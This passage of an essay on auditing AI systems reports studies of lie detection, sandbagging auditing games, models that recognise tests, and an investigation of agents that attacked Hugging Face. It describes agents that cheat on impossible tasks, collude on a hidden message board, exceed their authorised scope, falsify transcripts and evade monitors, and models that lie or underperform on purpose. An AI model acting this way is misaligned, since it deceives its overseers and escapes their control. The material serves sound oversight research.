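- **Computing power.** The auditor is itself a small neural network, called a probe, and the researchers changed its size.

The researchers trained a probe for each combination of number of responses and number of hidden layers, and recorded how well it did the audit. They could then draw curves through the combinations that gave equally good results. If 1,000 responses without any hidden layers were as useful as 100 responses with one layer, a company that refused to open its model could offer more responses instead.

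They applied this to three tasks:

| | Fairness | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 responses per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 exchanges per model |
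| Most useful resource | Data and computing power | Access | Access, up to the first hidden layer |

### Measuring unfair treatment

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate this gap:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.20. Deeper access reduced the average error in estimates of such gaps by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of responses, and more responses reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

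The gap in approval rates between groups depends only on the model's decisions, so auditors mainly need to see enough decisions, and access to the hidden layers doesn't add any applicants to their sample. If they simply compared approval rates for 50 applicants from each group, they would typically be off by about 0.10 because of chance. With 5,000 from each group, they would be off by about 0.01.

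Google's claim therefore has some merit when the question is only about results. But the gap doesn't show why the model treats the groups differently, and Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

### Catching a substituted answer

The second task tested whether auditors could catch a developer who was cheating. Suppose a lender's model rejected an applicant, and a regulator asks how the model treated that person. The lender instead returns the model's approval of a similar person. The auditor has to decide, from the applicant's details and the response, whether the model gave that response for that applicant.

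The researchers scored this task by AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen substituted answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

When the probe received only the model's prediction, it scored about 0.50, and no amount of data or computing power in the experiment made up for the missing access. A "yes" looks the same whoever it is for, so the probe would have to learn how the model decides before it could detect a wrong "yes".

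Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to AUROC, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still held details of the applicant that later layers had lost. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. Results improved with more queries, up to about 100 per model.

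The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In this experiment, the developer substituted a similar applicant who had received the opposite result, with the model roughly as confident as it was about the original applicant. Goyal and colleagues also tried a cruder version that ignored confidence and chose the nearest applicant with the opposite result. Those applicants tended to be borderline cases, so an auditor could detect the substitution from their raw scores alone almost every time.

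The cheating developer also handed over the real hidden layers for the substitute applicant. A more determined developer might forge those layers too. The researchers expect forging many layers to be harder than flipping an answer, but detecting the forgery would take a capable probe and many samples.

### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. In one exchange, Llama 3.3 replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got the question right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

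These are the average AUROC scores across the four models, with the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 exchanges | 3,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer, given 100 exchanges, scored slightly higher (0.92) than a probe with no hidden layers, given 3,000 (0.90). Nearly all the benefit came from the model's layer nearest the output. If this held for other models, a company could give auditors most of what they need for this task by sharing one layer's activations.

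But the benefit of deeper access varied from model to model. A smaller probe that saw only the reply text from all 3,000 exchanges scored 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Full access therefore added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral's model, extra data could also make up for missing hidden layers. A rule based on one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

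The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user said that the answer to a multiple-choice question would help build a weapon, and the model lied by choosing a different letter than it normally did. Scores there were 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than guessing.

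Deeper access sometimes worsened these results. In the multiple-choice setting, scores peaked when the probe used only the text and word probabilities, and fell slightly when it also used hidden layers. More training data also tended to lower scores when the probe used hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason.

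The lower score matters more for most real audits. Auditors can train a lie detector only on lies they can already identify, but they want it to catch lies that nobody has identified yet. A company that reports a score of 0.98 for its lie detector should also say whether it tested the detector on new kinds of lie.

All three tasks used trained classifiers in place of human auditors. People might do worse at spotting patterns in thousands of numbers, but they can follow up a suspicious reply with another question, which the classifiers could not do. The experiments did not include retraining or access to training data, which had been so important in the hidden-objective game. The models were tiny or openly available, so the exchange rates may differ for a frontier system.

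### Turning activations into words

Human auditors can't read activations directly, because they are long lists of numbers. Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers in each of its 80 layers for every token it processes. Several interpretability tools are meant to put these numbers into words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into a smaller set of active features, and another program labels each feature with a short description. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether they represent a certain topic.

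Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested how much such tools help. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They made four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, an approach inspired by the hidden-objective game. They then trained all 56 not to confess, at one of two strengths.

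The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools raised its success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none required access to the model's internals. One let the agent write the opening words of the model's reply and have the model continue. Another had the model write the user's next message, which could reveal what kind of conversation the model had trained on. A helper model supplied a wide range of prompts, and without it these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

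The tools that used the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

The extra tools took up the agent's limited time and sometimes misled it, though in theory extra access can't hurt an auditor, who can ignore a tool that doesn't help. One tool, honesty steering, altered the model's activations to make it more truthful. The altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

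These results don't show that ordinary customers can audit a model as well as insiders can. The best tools count as black-box, but they need control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The hospital engineer can't control that text from her chat window. On the hardest models, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

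### What the tools leave to the auditor

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation. With ordinary chat, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts on one version of the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. The tool gave the agent a topic, but it still had to ask the right questions and notice that the model was biased. With two of the black-box tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

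The agent couldn't always make that connection. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue: features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. It also misread clues available without access to the model's internals. When summaries of test conversations described a model growing increasingly enthusiastic, the agent mistook this for flattery.

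Human specialists might do better. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may close some of the gap. But the researchers deliberately trained these behaviours into the models, which can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, so faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real users' requests. To learn what caused the behaviour, it then made different edits to the request and collected 30 new answers for each one.

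For example, Google's Gemma 3 explained a short piece of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had evidently led the model to misinterpret the code.

The researchers then gave such cases to another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They reasoned that a good explanation of a behaviour should help predict when it will occur. Opus could use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in free text. It predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google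 made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how each tool was used.

The tools sometimes improved Opus's answers, for example by revealing that the model had memorised an association, but at other times they missed the relevant fact or pointed to a wrong conclusion. Their output nearly always mentioned both the part of the request that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the free-text tool explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who reads that the model was representing "range limits" near its mistake still has to judge whether the idea caused the mistake or merely accompanied it.

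Karvonen and colleagues made this test harder for the tools by allowing them only to read activations, not change them. They ruled out changes because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment itself. An auditor with full white-box access could change an activation and see whether the mistake went away.

Editing the request is often simpler and requires no access to the weights. A complete investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2. But auditors can edit only the text they control. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because a rule in the system prompt told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. If the hospital engineer's assistant had the same fault, she could keep rewording her question and never find the cause, because the software company wrote the rule and she can't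 see it.

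## Can an outsider tell when the provider or the model is misleading them?

The hospital engineer could ask the software company why its assistant called her flaw minor. The company might tell her the truth, or it might give a reason that fits the answer and hides the real one. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that someone who receives one automated decision, such as a credit score, and one explanation for it can't tell whether the service is honest.

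### A reason that fits the decision

Le Merrer and Trédan compare the dishonest service to a club bouncer who turns people away on a ground the law forbids. A provider can do the same in three steps:

1. Make the decision using the forbidden information.
2. Find a lawful rule that gives this person the same result.
3. Send the decision, with the lawful rule as the explanation.

Suppose a bouncer refuses everyone aged 60 or over, but the club may lawfully consider only shoes and jackets. Here are four invented guests:

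| Guest | Shoes | Jacket | Age | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | White | No | 62 | Refused | White shoes |
| Boris | Black | No | 71 | Refused | No jacket |
| Clara | White | Yes | 35 | Admitted | None |
| David | White | No | 49 | Admitted | None |

Anna can confirm that her shoes are white, but not that the club refuses everyone who wears white shoes. The bouncer could also cite many different rules to justify refusing her. The four combinations of shoes and jacket allow 2⁴ = 16 possible lawful rules, and eight of them refuse a guest dressed like Anna. However many features there are, half of all possible lawful rules give the result the provider needs.

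If Anna meets Clara, she learns that the bouncer's reason was at least incomplete. He could still reply that white shoes are fine with a jacket. The bouncer has no such reply if Anna meets David, who is dressed exactly as she is. No rule about shoes and jackets could refuse Anna and admit David, so the decision must have depended on something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair. They proved that a service has at least one incoherent pair if and only if its decisions depend on forbidden information.

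The proof assumes that the service always makes the same decision for the same input, and that the two people match on everything it may lawfully consider. A chatbot can answer identical requests differently by chance, so a tester would have to compare many answers to each version of a request.

Any two guests who dress alike but fall on either side of 60 will expose this bouncer. Real systems are harder to catch because they weigh many features, and a forbidden one may change the decision in only a few close cases. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers, with 24 features each. Swapping the forbidden features between customers (employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status) all together changed the decision 4.25% of the time. Swapping only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time.

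A tester who wants 99% confidence would need an estimated 160 pairs in the easier case and 2,555 in the harder one. A simple calculation from the average rates gives about 106 and 1,700. A tester who finds nothing after that many pairs still hasn't shown that the service is honest, since it might discriminate more rarely than the networks behind these estimates. The provider may also limit the number of requests or recognise artificial profiles.

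### Making an unfair system look fair

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company can give a misleading explanation to a whole group of people at once. Fairwashing means creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. The researchers' software searched for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agreed with an unfair model but treated two groups more equally.

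One model used US census data to predict whether people had high incomes, and its rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best list of rules offered to explain the model agreed with it on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditor who accepted this explanation would think the model less than half as biased as it was. On data about reoffending, the best list agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, so an auditor would be more likely to notice the mismatch.

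The rules also fitted slightly less well for people outside the group they were meant to satisfy, which might expose the company. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations can carry over to new people and even to other models. They expect such explanations to be hard to detect in practice.

A provider can also falsify the answers themselves. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated the minimum number of yes-or-no answers it would have to change to pass a fairness audit:

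changes = (true gap − permitted gap) × number of queries about the smaller group

If an auditor sends 200 queries about each group and the gap between the groups is one percentage point over the limit, the provider needs to change only 2 answers (0.01 × 200) to bring it down to the limit.

The auditor can include check queries whose true answers it already knows from another source. If 20 of the 400 queries are checks and the provider can't recognise them, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a provider that changes two answers and about an 88% chance of catching one that changes 40. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the provider answer a much larger set of questions, with a cryptographic method that lets the auditor retrieve the answers to the real audit questions without revealing which they are. The provider would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident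 of passing.

The researchers cite a case in which a company knew what outsiders would check. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found, so the regulators got a better impression of the site than its users did.

Auditors with access to a developer's code and data could detect some kinds of manipulation but not others. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that they could find parameters the developer had edited by hand. They could still miss a developer who trained many models and submitted the one that looked best, because retraining that model from the same code and data would reproduce it perfectly. To catch this, auditors would also need the developer to have registered in advance how it would choose a model. All of this assumes that developers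 don't forge their documents.

### Are larger models harder to audit?

A provider might also pass an audit honestly and change the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) asked how unfair the new model could be if it had to repeat every answer the auditor had received.

The gap between two groups' approval rates can lie anywhere from −1, where only one group gets approvals, to 1, where only the other does. That is a range of 2. If the provider's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the range still open after the audit is:

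remaining range = 2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested)

An auditor who tests 10% of each group reduces the range only from 2 to 1.8. Which people the auditor picks within each group makes no difference, because an answer about one person doesn't limit what the answer about another could be. So no strategy can give a better guarantee than random sampling.

The proof covers yes-or-no decisions about a finite set of possible inputs. An auditor can still estimate the gap well by random sampling if the provider keeps the same model. With a less flexible type of model, an auditor who knows the type can use each answer to infer something about the others, and so do better than random sampling.

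The researchers also tested four types of model on tables of data about students, criminal defendants and earners. The more flexible models generally left the provider more room to cheat. Flexibility isn't the same as size, and none of the four was a language model. Language models are very flexible, so they probably have the same problem, but these experiments don't show how severe it is.

### When the model recognises a test

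Outsiders can also be wrong about a system whose provider is honest. Evaluators assume that a model's behavior in tests predicts its behavior in use, but that inference is weaker when the model can tell it is being tested.

Suppose a model never breaks a rule in cases it classifies as tests but breaks it in 10% of other cases. If it classifies 40% of the evaluator's runs as tests, the evaluator will see violations in 6% of all runs. If it classifies 95% as tests, the figure falls to 0.5%. Its customers would still see violations in close to 10% of cases, provided it rarely misclassified their requests as tests. Tests can also overstate how often a model would cause harm in real use, because it might attack a computer network more freely if it classifies the network as simulated.

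A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a response will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI counts metagaming only where the model writes it in its chain of thought, so the count misses any test the model recognises without saying so.

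Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of it in the newer model but gives no figure. The difference between tests and real use matters more than the overall rate, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently in one. In OpenAI's November study, models wrote that they suspected a test far more often during one test than during real coding sessions, so they could partly tell the two apart.

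Even a perfect score is hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have become better at respecting limits, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. AISI saw Astra carry out simulated attacks on software suppliers, which is a good reason for that caution.

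Tests of dangerous knowledge raise a similar doubt. Outside evaluators disagreed about GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities in biology: Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Thezvi's best guess is that the model sensed it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. But the evaluators may simply have measured different skills.

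### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is hard to detect because a model that hides an ability can give the same answers as one that lacks it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at AISI, tested whether auditors could tell the difference.

A red team prepared five open-weight models and tested them on reasoning, science, programming, security and noughts and crosses. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless a secret signal appeared in their input. The red team could use the signal to prove that the models still had the ability. It had trained both to imitate a weaker model so that their mistakes would look natural. Cedar underperformed on many of the tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles. The other three models were honest, though the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing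 double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had the five models' weights and 160 person-hours, but at first could not retrain them. They classified only one model correctly. They were over 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but became less suspicious of Oak, so their score rose only to two out of five, below the 2.5 that guessing would average. Retraining Oak on the hacking puzzles would probably have exposed it, but they ran out of time.

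| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and rewording prompts | Missed Cedar and made the honest models look suspicious |
| Looking for signs of deception in activations | Gave useful evidence about a sandbagging model, but the odd habits caused false alarms |
| Retraining on a correct answer from the same test | Restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, but sometimes improved honest ones too |
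| Retraining on other tests, or to stop refusals | Did not reliably restore or reveal the hidden abilities |

Training on one correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's performance. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore not need to establish whether it was sandbagging. But the evaluator needs permission to retrain the model and a correct answer to train it on. If no stronger model is available to supply that answer, human experts would have to write it.

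The game had only one blue team, and its models may differ from a future model that sandbags for reasons of its own. The red team trained the behaviour in directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in their chains of thought, where an auditor might have noticed it. But abilities hidden this way may also be unusually easy to restore. In an easier trial game, black-box methods had mostly worked, though the auditors missed one sandbagging model.

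When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This shows that it can sandbag when told to, but doesn't show whether it does so unprompted.

### What a second source can settle

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, considered regulators who test a platform only through an interface that the platform provides. They proved that if the platform falsifies its answers and the false answers meet the fairness limit, regulators can't detect this from the answers alone, however many questions they ask. They propose comparing the answers with records that the platform doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. Researchers made such a comparison during the 2024 European Parliament elections and found significant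 differences between TikTok's official data-access interface and its public one.

The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In one experiment, the auditor guessed people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, the auditor would therefore expect about seven mismatches from an honest platform and about 19 from one that had falsified 10% of its answers. With 127 comparisons out of 750 total queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time.

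The auditor must get the error rate of these guesses from a source other than the platform, because a dishonest platform could exaggerate the rate and pass off falsified answers as ordinary mismatches. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) proposes statistical tests for a related trick, in which a company submits an unrepresentative sample of its decisions, but the authority again needs the original data for comparison.

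A second source helps with some of these limits more than others:

| Limit | Basis | What a second source would add |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation can't expose a false reason | Proof | Another person's decision can expose it, if the two people match |
| One interface can't expose falsified answers that meet the limit | Proof | Independent records can expose them |
| No choice of questions beats random sampling | Proof, for fully flexible yes-or-no models | Later records can reveal a change of model, but only in the cases they cover |
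| A model may behave better in tests than in use | Findings about particular models | Records of real use allow a direct comparison |
| Auditors mistake sandbagging models for weak ones, and the reverse | One game with five models | Retraining can reveal an ability, but not always why it was missing |

Comparing answers from different sources is harder for a frontier model than for a lender's yes-or-no system. An evaluator's version may lack the filters that customers face, which would make the answers differ even if the provider were honest. Goyal and colleagues' probes could catch substituted answers only when they had more than the model's prediction, which suggests that access to the model's internals could help here. The best check on a model that behaves well only in tests is a large record of its real use. The provider usually holds that record, so outsiders have to trust the provider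 to find out whether the model is misleading them.

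## What happened when outsiders investigated frontier systems?

In 2026, METR, the nonprofit that tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, twice gained access to records that developers normally keep private. It first examined four companies together to find out whether they could lose control of the AI agents they used internally. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools and acting on the results. A few months later, METR staff went into OpenAI to find out why some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

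### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought. Each also supplied private information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the company decided which private facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public report.

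The main question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

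To assess what the agents could do, METR combined its own tests with the companies' accounts of how they used them. The agents could finish some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

METR put little weight on staged tests when judging agents' motives, because a model may recognise them as tests. It relied more on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

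Private information mattered most when METR assessed the models' opportunity for harmful behaviour. METR judged that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies had told it about their models' architecture. None of the companies' best models could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. An outsider could not have established this by asking a chatbot questions. METR partly checked it by testing how well models performed without written reasoning. It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, which are harder to test. The monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could fail against a determined opponent.

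The architecture finding applies only to the models of February and March. If the press reports about GPT-6 Astra's design are right, OpenAI has since moved some of the reasoning out of the text, and METR would have to establish this finding again. METR expected its conclusions to become outdated. It warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

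### What METR left out

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public that it had withdrawn.

Companies could leave without the public being told, which limits what readers can infer from the report. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its confidential report and left, the public report would look the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the findings describe four companies that were willing to appear in the report, and other companies may be worse.

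Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. The report opens with a redaction statement, an evaluator's public note on whether the developer removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. METR says it noted every important redaction. It also says the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, which it did not note because the removals made no difference to its conclusions about risk. A reader with a different question, such as which company had the weakest monitoring, can't tell whether the answer was among the removed details.

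METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR links this practice to its need for good working relationships with the companies, which also made it slower to contest redactions. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

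METR stands by its conclusions, which are easier to believe because it is open about the terms it worked under. The report is good evidence about the general level of risk at four companies over one month, but it is little help to a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four to worry about.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Some of the exercises were impossible, and agents that received one often looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a place where they could leave one another messages. Roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could pass off a cheat as a real solution. Many of the agents stopped running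 at the same moment early on 12 July, which nobody has publicly explained, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises in late July and August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

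They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI also use them for other work?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the exercises themselves contribute to the misbehaviour?

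OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their training had led to the incident. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

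OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July onwards. OpenAI has said elsewhere that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either.

In July, METR had called for a broader investigation than the August inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

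### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after their drafts pointed out gaps in the evidence.

| Visit | What they had | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 200 more, and part of the message board | The full board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full board | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
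| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and the full board | Many transcripts lacked small portions |

The investigators found the second gap by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

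On the third visit, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the likely source of six more. They found no source for the remaining message, so the true rate of untraceable messages could be as high as about 5%, and the collection probably included nearly all the relevant agents.

The check works because each message is recorded both on the board and in its author's transcript. But both records came from OpenAI, so the check couldn't have revealed an agent missing from both. Hugging Face kept a separate record, and the time it gives for locking the agents out matches the transcripts.

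The extra material changed the investigators' findings. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On that visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. They also learned that agents had successfully falsified entries in the transcripts. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days it first planned, the public would probably have learned neither fact from the investigators' report. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could have chosen not to.

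### What stayed closed

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had less than black-box access to the research model, though they could read nearly everything it had written during the attack.

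The investigators could not rerun part of the episode with one thing changed. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra by telling it explicitly that unlisted targets were off limits. The report's explanation of why the agents attacked is therefore based on what the agents wrote at the time.

The agents' chains of thought were still very informative. The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 expressed interest in the scorer, the program that marks the exercises. The agents believed that it would read their transcripts and reject a correct answer if they had cheated to get it, but OpenAI's version made no such check. From the attack alone, the investigators might have guessed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and might never have learned that they were trying to evade this nonexistent check.

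The reasoning also shows that many agents recognised the attack as out of scope. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The public can read much less of this material than the investigators could. Their confidential report to OpenAI contained over 100 raw excerpts, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked any part whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because they understood it too poorly to paraphrase without sounding more certain than they were. With the raw text, readers could at least have seen what was ambiguous.

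OpenAI's cybersecurity filters also caused problems at first when the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, presumably because a record of a break-in looks a lot like a request for help with one. OpenAI then let them use Sol without those filters, and Wijk and colleagues call this access crucial to their work. Even a customer who had obtained the same transcripts might not have been able to analyse them with the public version.

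### Handing the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is more than 30 working years. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, models could in principle process the same amount of text in just over three minutes.

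The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on Sol. A typical search had three steps:

1. Sol went through every transcript, one portion at a time, looking for a single kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote a report.
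3. The investigators read parts of the report and checked some of the original passages.

They ran twelve such searches over the full set. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt describes their output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had little time to read the results of some searches, including one about how the attacking agents organised themselves into teams. One investigator half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

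The quality of the results varied with the task:

| Task | AI readers' result | What the investigators learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Find agents that considered alerting a human | 10 cases | Only 3 to 6 were real |
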